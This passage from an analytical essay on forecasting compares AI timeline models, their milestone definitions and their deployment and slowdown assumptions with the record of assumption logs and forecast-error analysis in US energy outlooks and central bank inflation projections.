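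Davidson's November argument doesn't address this problem, because it is about measuring past gains, not finding new ones. Cunningham and colleagues partly answer it by suggesting that researchers may have found so many methods that work best in large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If so, AI researchers with fixed chips could search for methods that suit those chips instead. Academic groups with little compute already do this to some extent, but nobody has shown that this approach can produce gains as large as the transformer's.

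Scale-dependence could even make a later takeoff faster. Forethought notes that larger training runs may allow new kinds of improvement. If AI took over research when companies could train with 10³² operations, it might find many methods that are out of reach at 10²⁷. Estimates of *r* from past data could then be too low for a takeoff that starts after several more years of compute growth.

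## Assumptions about deployment, policy and the event being dated

Forecasters who agree about compute, algorithms and research automation can still publish dates decades apart if they are predicting different events. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. The two dates ought to be close, because machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job. The AI Futures Project, which cites both figures, suspects that most experts haven't thought much about such forecasts.

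### What each milestone requires

The last three milestones in this table come from the AI Futures Project. The project judges the system as if it were placed in the present day, so that the standard doesn't rise as people get more help from AI.

| Milestone | Test | Requires wide use? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | Yes |
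| Full economic automation, in Davidson's model | Could do every cognitive task in the economy | No |
| Automated Coder (AC) | Could do all of an AI company's coding as fast as its programmers would without AI, using 5% of the company's compute | No |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Is also as good at choosing and interpreting experiments as a staff whose members all match the company's best researcher | No |
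| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Could do 95% of US remote jobs, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare | No |

Only transformative AI depends on what happens outside the company that builds the system. Bio Anchors was meant to forecast transformative AI, but it estimated the date of a training run. Anyone who reads its median as the date of an economic upheaval therefore assumes that the upheaval would follow the training run almost immediately.

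TED-AI could exist well before it is widely used, even if a shortage of chips were the only obstacle. To pass the test, it needs to do only a tenth of those remote jobs at a time, using half of the AI computing power in the United States. A system that barely passed would need five times the country's present AI computing power to do them all. If U.S. capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, as worldwide capacity recently did, it will reach that level in about 20 months. The wait would be shorter if the system arrived later or ran more efficiently.

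Even forecasts by the same group can be hard to compare when they date different events. The superhuman coder in AI 2027's forecast had to match a company with 30 times as many programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. The same group's automated coder (AC) has a weaker efficiency requirement, so it should arrive sooner.

The word "superintelligence" causes similar confusion. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) applies it to both SAR and TED-AI. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats a forecast of TED-AI as a forecast of superintelligence. The AI Futures Project reserves the word for a later milestone, at which AI is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. Mowshowitz also lists other events that people date, including AI's first major effects on the physical world and the point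 after which human decisions no longer matter.

### How deployment enters the models

In the *AI as Normal Technology* slides, Narayanan distinguishes four stages in the spread of new technology. First, researchers develop a method, such as language models. Companies then turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Next, early adopters use these products, for example to make simple apps. Eventually, people and organisations adapt to what the technology allows. Forecasts of the AC, SAR and TED-AI milestones all date the first stage.

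Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, goes further. It links AI to the economy in a loop:

1. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute.
2. Compute used for training determines which tasks AI can do, and compute used for running the models determines how many "digital workers" do them.
3. The digital workers raise economic output.
4. Part of the extra output pays for more investment.

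Expanding quickly costs extra. For capital other than computing hardware, such as factories, the cost of an expansion is

cost = *I* + *a* × *I*² ÷ (2*K*)

Here *K* is the existing stock of capital, *I* is the amount added in a year at normal prices, and *a* is an adjustment parameter measured in years. If *a* is 2, expanding the stock by 10% in a year costs 10% more than normal, and doubling it in a year costs twice as much. Computing hardware has its own adjustment cost. Users can change these settings, so someone who thinks the economy can build data centres very quickly can see how much that belief affects the result.

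Users also choose what happens to workers whose tasks AI takes over. By default, they move at once to tasks that AI can't do yet. In the alternative, they never move. The choice matters because in *GATE*, as in AI research, the tasks that still need people hold back the rest. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and unlimited AI labour wherever AI can do the work, the economy's total labour input can grow at most by these factors:

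| Share of tasks automated | Workers move freely | Workers never move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4× | 2× |
| 90% | 100× | 10× |
| 99% | 10,000× | 100× |

Output would grow less than labour input, because it also depends on capital and natural resources. But at 90% automation, an assumption about retraining changes the limit on labour tenfold, even if what AI can do stays the same.

*GATE* still leaves out much of what people mean by slow adoption, such as the need to rewrite laws, persuade hospital boards or reorganise offices. In the model, once AI can do a task, only the cost and availability of computing power limit its use. There are no rules reserving some occupations, such as judge, for people, although Epoch suggests adding them. The model also assumes that a single planner makes every investment decision for the good of society, which could make investment in AI research far higher than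 in a real market. Users can correct for this by reducing the planner's perceived return on research.

Other omissions, such as AI's effect on research outside AI, could make the economic effects projected by *GATE* too small. Users can add some policies to the model, such as a limit on the size of training runs or a tax on hardware, and compare the results with and without them.

Most timeline models leave out deployment, which can make their forecasts too slow as well as too fast. Wide use of AI could speed up takeoff, for example by helping to produce more chips. In December 2025, Lifland put the chance of going from AC to superintelligence within three years at 60%, up from the AI Futures Model's 43%, largely to allow for such effects.

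Extrapolating revenue comes closer to dating wide use, because customers have to pay for the systems. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year and that this was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gives this method some weight but admits that growth levelled off in every earlier fast-growing technology sector.

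### Dates that assume nobody slows down

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project acknowledged that they had never made clear whether their dates were for when milestones would actually arrive, or for when they would arrive if work went as fast as technically feasible, without a government slowdown, for example. Their supplementary material implied that they had allowed for slowdowns, but they had barely thought about it, and some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none. They decided that all their future forecasts would assume the fastest feasible progress, because they thought this more informative than trying to estimate how likely various slowdowns were.

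The dates are therefore conditional, like many central bank forecasts. To turn such a date into an ordinary prediction, a reader has to add the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a reader sees a 30% chance of one severe enough to rule out the milestone for decades. The milestone then has an even chance of arriving by the date when the published forecast reaches

0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 71%

In Kokotajlo's August forecast for AC, that date falls between his median of November 2027 and his 90th percentile of April 2030. In Lifland's, it could fall anywhere from January 2030 to October 2070. Lifland's date could move much further because his forecast gives more weight to a very late arrival. If a reader thinks such a slowdown is more likely than not, there is no date in the period by which AC has even odds of arriving.

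Dates published before August are harder to use. When two authors disagreed, or one changed a median, part of the difference may have come from how they treated slowdowns, and readers can't tell how much from the published numbers alone.

The new condition is also less precise than it looks. In November, Lifland and colleagues said their forecasts assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. An electricity shortage could keep progress well below what is technically feasible without anyone deciding to slow it, so the two wordings treat it differently.

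If governments impose a pause and no SAR appears in 2027, the forecast won't have been wrong, because its condition won't have been met. The forecasters hope for this outcome, and in the same post they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

### Whether adoption sets the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually even if nobody tries to delay it. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which they also consider transformative. They expect adoption to trail invention by decades in fields where mistakes are dangerous.

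They restated the position in November 2026 with a new co-author. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will do more to determine when society feels the effects. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They don't treat such delays as fixed, and want to know whether computer simulations or different regulation could shorten drug testing.

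Different definitions explain only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with the AI 2027 authors. Someone could consistently expect a SAR in 2027 and several decades of gradual economic change after it. But in the two groups' joint article for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the AI 2027 authors expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year improvement.

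AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly once it existed. A narrower reply is that even if hospitals and courts adopt AI slowly, a company that builds an AI researcher can use it to automate its own research. If that makes progress much faster, the company could have a far more capable system before most of the economy has adopted the previous one.

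METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence for this reply. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

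The size of the acceleration is much less certain. METR's twofold estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how the team reached its conclusions.

Tadepalli argues that even a large acceleration would be evidence only about automating AI research. People who expect slower progress often doubt the next step, from SAR to TED-AI, because it may require data from fields outside AI research. The AI Futures Project describes its own model's conversion of research ability into general ability as very rough. If the data has to come from hospitals, factories or law firms, slow adoption would delay the development of AI as well as its effects, and the reply about in-house research would apply only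 up to SAR.

Tadepalli also doubts how much AI helps with research now. In informal polls at Anthropic, reported speed-ups reached 12-fold in October 2026. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made researchers even seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of them than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about this kind of trade-off, the median researcher would have given up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's compute, to keep using the latest models instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli infers from this a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold.

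That figure leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, so it understates AI's total contribution. But OpenAI's question closely resembles the informal test for AC, which is whether a company would rather lose its programmers than its coding AI. If companies regularly asked programmers how many colleagues they would give up to keep using AI at all, forecasters could track how close AC was without choosing a time horizon for it.

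Both sides have named evidence that would change their views. In December 2025, Kokotajlo listed several things that would move his dates:

- **Benchmarks.** If trends continued or sped up, he would expect AI sooner.
- **Uplift.** Reliable measurements of how much AI speeds up coding could lead him to rebuild the model around them.
- **Revenue.** Growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would point to earlier dates, and growth of twofold or less to later ones.

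He expected little new evidence about takeoff within a year and thought disputes about how to model it mattered more. METR's report then became the biggest reason for the authors' November revision. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven acceleration as large as the one they inferred from the report.

According to a comment in the forum discussion *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Without an agreed test of "fairly general", it is hard to judge whether such an assistant exists. Kapoor and colleagues now propose a more specific test in their CRUX project, which gives AI agents long, open-ended tasks, including AI research. In the first round, expert reviewers unambiguously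 rejected the papers the agents wrote. The group plans to repeat the tests as models improve.

METR's evidence came mostly from tasks with clear answers. Kapoor and colleagues already accept that AI is improving rapidly on such tasks, so the evidence gives them little reason to change their minds. Open-ended research would be a fairer test for both sides, because a SAR must by definition choose and interpret experiments as well as the best people do. If reviewers still reject the agents' papers in late 2027, that would count against a SAR having arrived. If reviewers start to accept them, Kapoor and colleagues would have the early warning they designed the tests to give.

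## Assumption registers and the record of energy forecasting

An assumption register is a maintained list of a forecast's assumptions, with the value, source and confidence for each and the signs that would show it to be wrong. Kokotajlo wrote part of one when he listed the evidence that would change his predicted dates. Few AI forecasters keep a register, but energy forecasters have published their assumptions for decades, and researchers have closely studied the errors in those forecasts. That record gives some idea of how much the practice helps.

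### What a register contains

The UK government asks its analysts to keep an "assumptions log". According to the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), the official guidance on checking analysis, each entry should describe the assumption, quantify its effect and reliability, and record who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. Analysts who leave any of this out have to explain why. Someone other than the analyst has to check the work. The documentation should also state whether the assumptions have a limited lifespan or hold only under certain conditions. Analysts can give data a "sunset date", after which someone should review or replace the data.

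*Assumptions and caveats log*, an example log published online, gives each assumption two red, amber or green ratings, one for the quality of the evidence and one for the effect on the result. An assumption based on recent, validated data is rated green for quality, and one based only on opinion is rated red. Two ratings are more useful than one because a poorly supported assumption needs little attention if it barely changes the result.

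The table below is a sample register for the earlier example, in which effective compute has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude from its 2020 level. After seven years of 10.7-fold annual growth, 4.8 orders of magnitude would remain at the start of 2027. They would take another 4.7 years, so the forecast date is late 2031.

| Assumption | Source | Confidence | Sign of error | Effect on the date |
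|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI needs 10¹² times the effective compute of 2020 | Comparisons with biology | Low | AI does nearly all AI research while more than two orders of magnitude remain | 1 year for each order of magnitude |
| Training compute grows 3.6-fold a year | Epoch's figures | Medium | Growth below 2.5-fold for two years running | 0.8 years later at 2.5-fold |
| Algorithmic progress is 3-fold a year | Epoch's figures | Low | Developers match last year's model with far more or far less than a third of the compute | 0.9 years later at 2-fold, 1.1 years earlier at 6-fold |
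| Training data keep improving | None (implied by the line above) | Low | Newer text stops improving models trained on a fixed budget | 2 years later if data supplied two-thirds of algorithmic progress |
| AI does not speed up AI research | None (the formula leaves it out) | Very low | Developers measure faster progress due to AI | 1.5 years earlier if algorithmic progress rises to 9-fold |
| Nobody deliberately slows development | Chosen by the forecaster | Medium | A binding limit on training runs | Later by about the length of the slowdown |

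The fifth assumption already looks false, because METR estimated in autumn 2026 that AI had roughly doubled Anthropic's pace. Anyone keeping this register would have to change the formula or explain why they hadn't.

The last column also needs regular updates. In 2020, sixfold algorithmic progress would have brought the date forward by 2.7 years, but with less than five years left, the same change brings it forward by only 1.1 years. A tenfold error in the requirement still moves the date by a year. Forecasters should therefore shift effort from growth rates to the requirement as the forecast date approaches.

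To meet the UK guidance, the register would also need a date and a reason for each value, and the names of the people responsible. The guidance doesn't require a column for signs that an assumption is wrong, but one is worth adding when the forecast is for something decades away. Without it, people might not discover a wrong assumption until the forecast has failed.

### What AI forecasters publish

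AI forecasters already publish much of this information in other forms. AI 2027 has long technical supplements and public code for its timelines model. Epoch's *GATE* and the AI Futures Model run on web pages where readers can change the inputs and see how the results change. In one respect these interactive models are better than a written register, because the effect they show for each assumption always matches the current model, and readers can change several assumptions at once.

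These publications usually don't give each input an owner, a review date, or a test that could show it was wrong. The AI Futures Project comes closest to doing this. Each author chooses his own values and so in practice owns them, and the group updated its forecasts several times in 2026. But Kokotajlo's list of evidence applied to his dates as a whole rather than to individual inputs. If AI companies' revenue had only doubled in 2026, the list would have implied a later date without identifying which input to change.

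A register might also have revealed the group's confusion about whether its dates allowed for government slowdowns. If the register had required one person to write down that assumption and another to approve it, they would probably have noticed the disagreement before August 2026.

### Energy forecasts that assumed unchanged laws

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, has published its *Annual Energy Outlook* since 1982. The outlook projects American energy production, use and prices, often more than 20 years ahead. EIA publishes the assumptions in a companion report, and since 1996 it has also compared its past projections with actual outcomes.

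EIA's main projection, called the Reference case, takes its initial paths for oil prices and economic growth from outside the energy model. It also assumes that current laws stay in force and that temporary policies end on schedule. EIA wrote in a 1998 edition of its *Annual Energy Outlook Forecast Evaluation* that the assumption about laws and policies "virtually guarantees that the forecasts will be in error". It keeps the assumption because officials need a baseline to compare new policies with.

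The direction of some of these errors is predictable. Congress repeatedly extended tax credits for wind and solar power after the Reference case had assumed that they would expire, so the projections for both were usually too low. New laws also tend to reduce the energy used per dollar of economic output, so projections of that ratio were usually too high. These are some of the results in EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022):

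| Quantity | Average error | Share of projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Solar generation | 46% | 20% |
| Wind generation | 29% | 16% |
| Coal-fired generation | 49% | 98% |
| Energy used per dollar of output | 12% | 96% |
| Nuclear generation | 4% | 63% |

Policy was only part of the reason. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) also attributes the growth of wind and solar power to rapidly falling costs and better performance. Coal lost ground in the 2010s mainly because shale gas became cheap. A reader who knew that the Reference case assumed unchanged laws could have adjusted for the tax credits but would still have missed the shale boom.

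The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, made a larger error about solar power. In 2010 its *World Energy Outlook* projected that the world would have 180 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2024. The world had about 40 gigawatts at the end of 2010, so reaching 180 by 2024 required adding only 10 gigawatts a year, less than the roughly 17 added in 2010. Capacity passed 180 gigawatts in early 2015, nine years ahead of the projection.

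Later outlooks repeated the mistake. Each started from the latest, higher rate of installation and projected that it would stay nearly flat. Yearly installations instead grew to about 50 gigawatts in 2015, about 100 in 2017 and more than 300 in 2023.

The IEA replies that its main scenario shows where existing and announced policies would lead, and is not a forecast. This is a fair answer to people who read one outlook as a prediction, but a weak defence of a long series of outlooks that were all wrong in the same direction. Solar panels also became cheaper faster than the agency had assumed, and their price is not a government policy. If the agency had agreed on a sign of error, such as installations exceeding the projected level for two years in a row, it would have had to review its solar assumptions by about 2012.

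### Whether the errors shrank

Energy forecasts made before 1980 were poor. According to Berkeley Lab's summary of a review of long-term forecasts, forecasters had not expected businesses and households to respond to the oil shocks of the 1970s by using energy more efficiently. EIA's projections improved greatly between 1978 and the early 1980s, but the effects of the shocks were also fading by then.

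After that, the improvement stopped. O'Neill and Desai (2003), in *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption*, compared the outlooks from 1982 to 2002 with what happened. On average, projections of total energy use were wrong by about 2% up to nine years ahead and by 3% to 4% at 10 to 13 years. Later outlooks were no more accurate than earlier ones when projecting the same number of years ahead, even after EIA adopted a more detailed model for its 1994 outlook.

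The errors were small partly because two larger ones cancelled out. Energy use equals economic output multiplied by energy intensity, the energy used per dollar of output. In projections ten or more years ahead, output was more than 15% too high on average and intensity more than 15% too low. If both errors are exactly 15%, projected energy use as a share of the true figure is

1.15 × 0.85 = 0.98

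With both errors, the projection was only 2% too low. If EIA had corrected economic output but not energy intensity, it would have been 15% too low. O'Neill and Desai warned that improving only one of these forecasts would make the projections of energy use worse. Winebrake and Sakva (2006), in *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts*, found that errors in different sectors, such as homes and industry, offset each other in a similar way.

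When a forecast's errors offset each other, using a register to correct one assumption at a time can make the forecast less accurate until someone finds the opposite error. The errors in Bio Anchors were mostly in the same direction, so correcting any of them would have helped, but nobody could have known that in 2020.

In *Understanding Errors in EIA Projections of Energy Demand*, Fischer, Herrnstadt and Morgenstern (2008) adjusted 22 years of projections for errors in the assumed economic output, oil prices and weather. Even after these adjustments, EIA had underestimated total energy demand by an average of 2% a year over the following one to five years. For individual fuels and sectors, the consistent errors reached 7% a year. The remaining errors probably came from the model's equations and internal parameters, which are harder for outsiders to check than an oil price.

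EIA's later errors were in the opposite direction. American energy use has been roughly flat since the mid-2000s, while one outlook after another projected growth. In its 2022 review, which covers outlooks since 1994, EIA found that 81% of its projections of total energy use had been too high, with an average error of 9.2%. (This average includes projections further ahead than most of those O'Neill and Desai studied, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.)

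For 15 of 17 quantities in the outlook, very large errors also made up a larger share of the projections for 2005–2014 than of those for the decade before. Energy markets were more volatile in those years, with the shale boom and a financial crisis, so the forecasters may have been just as skilled as before but faced a harder task.

EIA's short-term oil forecasts show a similar pattern. *Asymmetry and Interdependence when Evaluating U.S. Energy Information Administration Forecasts* (Garratt, Petrella and Zhang, 2022) examines forecasts made up to six quarters ahead between 1983 and 2019. Until the late 1990s, EIA tended to underestimate oil demand and supply and overestimate prices. In the following decade it underestimated prices and somewhat overestimated demand and supply, and after 2010 the earlier errors returned. Correcting for one period's errors would therefore have made the next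 period's forecasts worse.

### Core assumptions and assumption drag

In *Forecasting* (1978), published before the first *Annual Energy Outlook*, the political scientist William Ascher examined fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He concluded that a forecast's accuracy depends more on its core assumptions than on its method. Core assumptions are the forecaster's basic beliefs about how the world is changing, such as whether families are getting smaller. The method is mainly a way to work out what those beliefs imply, so an elaborate model based on an outdated belief can be less accurate than a simple calculation based on a current one.

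Ascher called the habit of keeping outdated core assumptions "assumption drag". O'Neill and Desai describe an example from oil forecasting. After prices jumped in 1979 and 1980, most analysts expected them to keep rising. By 1986, the price had fallen to less than half its 1981 level, and 1980 forecasts of the 1990 price were wrong by a factor of two to three.

EIA's experience partly fits Ascher's conclusion, since a more detailed model did not clearly improve accuracy. The evidence from oil price forecasts is more mixed. An analysis cited by O'Neill and Desai attributes the errors for the early 1980s mainly to inputs, including economic growth and non-OPEC oil supply, and those for the late 1980s mainly to models in which demand responded too little to price changes.

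A model represents its assumption about how strongly people respond to prices as a parameter that few readers ever see. Ascher's rule is therefore only useful if forecasters look for core assumptions in their equations as well as their inputs. In an AI forecast, one such assumption is that research needs large experiments, which determines how far extra AI researchers can speed up progress on a fixed number of chips.

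A register can reduce assumption drag if it includes dates for rechecking each assumption. Cotra disclosed how little research lay behind her figure for algorithmic progress, but the published model included no date for rechecking the figure. Dates wouldn't have helped with EIA's assumption of unchanged laws, because the agency has reviewed that assumption many times and kept it on purpose.

### Error ranges based on past forecasts

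Forecasters can also estimate their uncertainty without knowing which assumption will fail. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, did this for 18 quantities in the *Annual Energy Outlook*. Their most successful method has three steps:

1. Collect the percentage errors of past projections, grouped by how many years ahead each one looked.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of each group, which measures how widely the errors spread.
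3. Draw a bell curve of that width around the new projection.

If the standard deviation for projections ten years ahead is 10% and the new projection is 100, the true value has about a two-thirds chance of being between 90 and 110. For prices, Kaack and colleagues used logarithms, because a price can triple but can't fall by more than 100%.

They built the ranges from data up to 2002 and tested them on the outlooks of 2003 to 2014. EIA publishes alternative scenarios with each outlook, such as higher oil prices or faster economic growth, and many readers treat the highest and lowest as the limits of what is likely. On average, only 14% of the actual values fell within those limits. Ranges based on past errors were significantly more accurate than the scenarios for nearly all the quantities.

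EIA chose its scenarios to show how much individual assumptions matter, not to cover most of what could happen. Changing the assumptions on a list, usually one or two at a time, leaves out everything that isn't on the list. In some years, natural gas production exceeded even EIA's scenario for unusually plentiful supply. Past forecast errors reflect every earlier surprise, whether or not anyone had listed its cause.

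Kaack and colleagues also tested whether past errors could improve the projections. If EIA had usually been 5% too high, for example, a forecaster could lower the next projection by 5%. Correcting the projections this way made them worse for most of the quantities, with coal production and residential energy use as the exceptions. Past errors were a good guide to the size of future errors but not to their direction. For ten of the 18 quantities, assuming no change would have been more accurate than EIA's projection, although many trends levelled off during that decade, which favoured the no-change method.

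By 2020, EIA was publishing the standard deviations of its past errors. Readers can now find both the assumptions behind a projection and a measure of how far off similar projections have been.

AI forecasters can't yet do the same for their main dates. EIA had about 30 outlooks to learn from, with new outcomes every year. A timeline forecast predicts a single event that hasn't happened, so it has no past errors. Forecasters could start collecting errors for quantities they can check every year, such as training compute, company revenue and time horizons. Cotra's January 2026 forecast of time horizons is the kind of record they would need, but a useful range would take many such forecasts.

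Kaack and colleagues suggest another method for when the forecasting record is short, which is to measure how much the quantity itself has changed over past periods of the same length as the forecast. In their tests it was the best method for three quantities and the second best for eight. Epoch has data on training compute since 2010, so an AI forecaster could measure how much compute's growth rate has varied between five-year periods and use that variation as the range for the next five years. Like the first method, this would understate the uncertainty if AI research is about to change more than it has since 2010.

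Kaack and colleagues recommend using ranges based on past forecast errors together with scenarios, which help readers understand and compare the assumptions. A register could complement a range in a similar way. The range gives a realistic idea of how wrong the forecast could be, but it doesn't show what to change if the forecast starts to go wrong. A register gives the forecaster specific values to check.

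### How much registers helped

EIA's projections did not become clearly more accurate in the decades after it began publishing its assumptions. This is weaker evidence against registers than it seems, because no similar agency made the same projections without publishing its assumptions to show how large the errors would otherwise have been. EIA also had a reason to keep an assumption it knew was wrong, while most AI forecasters are trying to get the date right.

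Publishing assumptions helped people find the causes of errors. Fischer and colleagues could separate EIA's wrong inputs from the rest of its error only because EIA had published those inputs. The agency has also acted on what it learned about renewable energy. It identified policy as a major influence outside the Reference case, and it has significantly revised its model's inputs since 2015, after years of projecting too little wind and solar power.

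AI forecasters could find such errors sooner, because their models are much easier to rerun. O'Neill and Desai wanted to measure how much wrong starting data had affected each EIA projection. Rerunning the agency's model with corrected data was impractical, so they had to assume that the initial error stayed the same size throughout the projection. If Davidson's takeoff model had come with a register that scheduled a yearly review of each input, someone might have made most of John Crox's 2025 correction earlier.

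## Conditioning assumptions in macroeconomic forecasting

Economic forecasters find out much sooner than AI forecasters whether they were right. Central banks publish projections of inflation and growth every quarter, usually for two or three years ahead, along with the conditioning assumptions behind them. The Bank of England takes its assumptions about energy prices from futures markets, about interest rates from financial market expectations, and about taxes and public spending from announced government policy.

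Because the assumed paths are on record, staff can later rerun the same model with the actual values and see how much of the forecast error disappears.

### Dividing an error between inputs and model

The calculation has two parts:

total error = (rerun − forecast) + (outcome − rerun)

The rerun is the forecast the model would have produced with the actual inputs. The first bracket is the error from wrong inputs. The second is the error from everything else, including wrong equations, poor judgement and events that no input represents.

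Suppose a model sets inflation at 2% plus 0.05 percentage points for every 1% rise in energy prices. The forecaster assumes that energy prices will rise by 10% and forecasts inflation of 2.5%. Energy prices instead rise by 50%, and inflation is 7%. With the right energy price, the model would have forecast 4.5%. The wrong energy assumption therefore accounts for 2 points of the 4.5-point error, and the other 2.5 points have other causes.

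The forecaster now decides that each 1% rise in energy prices really adds 0.1 points, and repeats the exercise with the improved model:

| | Energy prices rise 10%, as assumed | Energy prices rise 50%, as happened |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Improved model | 3.0% | 7.0% |

In the improved model, the same mistake about energy prices accounts for 4 points of the error, and the flaw in the old model accounts for only half a point. The two mistakes multiply each other, so 2 of the 4.5 points belong to both, and the choice of model determines which mistake they are counted under. A forecaster has to rerun the old model to find out how good it was.

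### The European Central Bank's inflation errors

In the first quarter of 2022, euro area inflation was 2.0 percentage points higher than staff at the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks had projected one quarter earlier. This was their largest one-quarter-ahead error since the projections began in 1998. *What explains recent errors in the inflation projections of Eurosystem and ECB* (Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues, 2022) attributed 1.6 of the 2.0 points to conditioning assumptions, and about three-quarters of recent errors on average. Energy accounted for most of this. Wholesale gas prices were rising by 540% a year at the end of 2021, which earlier futures prices had not reflected. The paper attributed the remaining quarter mainly to supply bottlenecks, the reopening of the economy after the pandemic and a tighter labour market than expected.

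The three-quarters figure probably understates the models' share of the error. ECB staff had long used the oil price to represent energy prices in general, because oil and gas prices moved together. The 2022 analysis attributed all energy inflation not explained by oil prices and exchange rates to errors about gas and electricity prices. Some of that inflation came from mistakes about how quickly wholesale prices reach household bills, which are faults in the model.

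Using oil prices alone to project energy inflation was a structural assumption that did little harm for two decades. Errors in the assumed oil price typically explained about 90% of the one-quarter-ahead error in energy inflation before the pandemic, but about 40% from 2020 to 2023. Staff later added gas to the models separately. Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2024), in *An update on the accuracy of recent Eurosystem/ECB staff projections for short-term*, found that even with this change and perfect knowledge of future oil and gas prices, staff would have greatly underestimated energy inflation in 2022.

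The share of the overall inflation error that the inputs could not explain also grew during 2022, reaching 50% in the third quarter and almost 100% in the fourth (Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues, 2023, *An updated assessment of short-term inflation projections by Eurosystem and ECB staff*). By the fourth quarter the error itself had shrunk to its normal pre-pandemic size, so the models had not suddenly become worse.

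A longer record gives a steadier picture. Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2024), in *The empirical performance of ECB/Eurosystem staff inflation projections since 2000*, recalculated the projections for 2012 to early 2024 as if staff had known the inputs in advance. The typical errors (root mean squared errors, in percentage points) were:

| Projection | As published | With actual inputs |
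|---|---|---|
| One quarter ahead | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| One year ahead | 2.40 | 1.70 |
| Two years ahead | 2.66 | 1.60 |

Correct inputs would have reduced the typical error by 23% one quarter ahead and by 40% two years ahead. Correcting only the assumptions that staff take from markets, such as oil prices and interest rates, would have reduced the two-year error by 19%. The rest of the improvement comes from correcting foreign demand, trading partners' export prices and food prices. The calculation leaves out gas prices, and correcting those too would have reduced the errors further.

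Short-term accuracy returned roughly to its pre-pandemic level in 2023. Bobasu and Pierluigi (2026), in *Learning from misses*, confirm that errors have narrowed, and think this probably reflects both milder shocks and better forecasts. Energy prices then became a problem again. The ECB's *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, June 2026* (2026) raised projected inflation for 2026 by 0.4 percentage points from the March figure, largely because of higher assumed energy and food prices. The baseline still follows futures markets, but the September projections, which Lane (2026) presented in *Outlook for the euro area economy*, also include milder, adverse and severe paths for energy prices.

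### A multiplier that nobody had written down

Correcting a forecast's inputs can reveal that the forecast had another fault without identifying it. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found one such fault by comparing forecast errors across countries.

In 2010, many European governments were planning large budget cuts. Forecasters knew about the plans and lowered their growth forecasts accordingly. How far they lowered them depended on the fiscal multiplier, which is the amount by which output falls for each euro of cuts. Blanchard and Leigh (2013), in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, took the IMF's forecasts from early 2010 for 26 European economies and fitted this equation to their growth over 2010 and 2011:

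growth forecast error = *a* + *b* × planned budget cuts

The error is actual growth minus forecast growth, and the cuts are measured as a percentage of GDP. If forecasters had used the right multiplier, *b* would be zero, because their forecasts would already have accounted for the effect of the cuts. Instead, *b* was about −1.1, so for each additional 1% of GDP that a government planned to cut, output fell about 1.1% further below the forecast.

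Informal evidence suggested that forecasters had been using a multiplier of about 0.5. The true multiplier would then have been about 0.5 + 1.1 = 1.6. A government planning cuts of 3% of GDP would have expected to lose 1.5% of output but would have lost about 4.8%.

The forecasters had published their growth figures and knew the planned cuts, but the multiplier was only implicit in how much they lowered their growth forecasts when a government announced cuts. Blanchard and Leigh had to infer it from the forecast errors, which were largest where the planned cuts were largest. A list of conditioning assumptions would not have revealed the problem, because forecasters could have the planned cuts exactly right and still get growth badly wrong.

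One objection is that countries with weak banks or heavy debts might have cut more and also grown less for other reasons. Blanchard and Leigh added measures of these problems to the equation, and the relationship remained. A column on the economics site VoxEU cites OECD research suggesting that the result depends on including Greece, which would make it much less general. CPB, a Dutch economic research agency, updated the estimates and found no evidence that multipliers were still higher than before the crisis.

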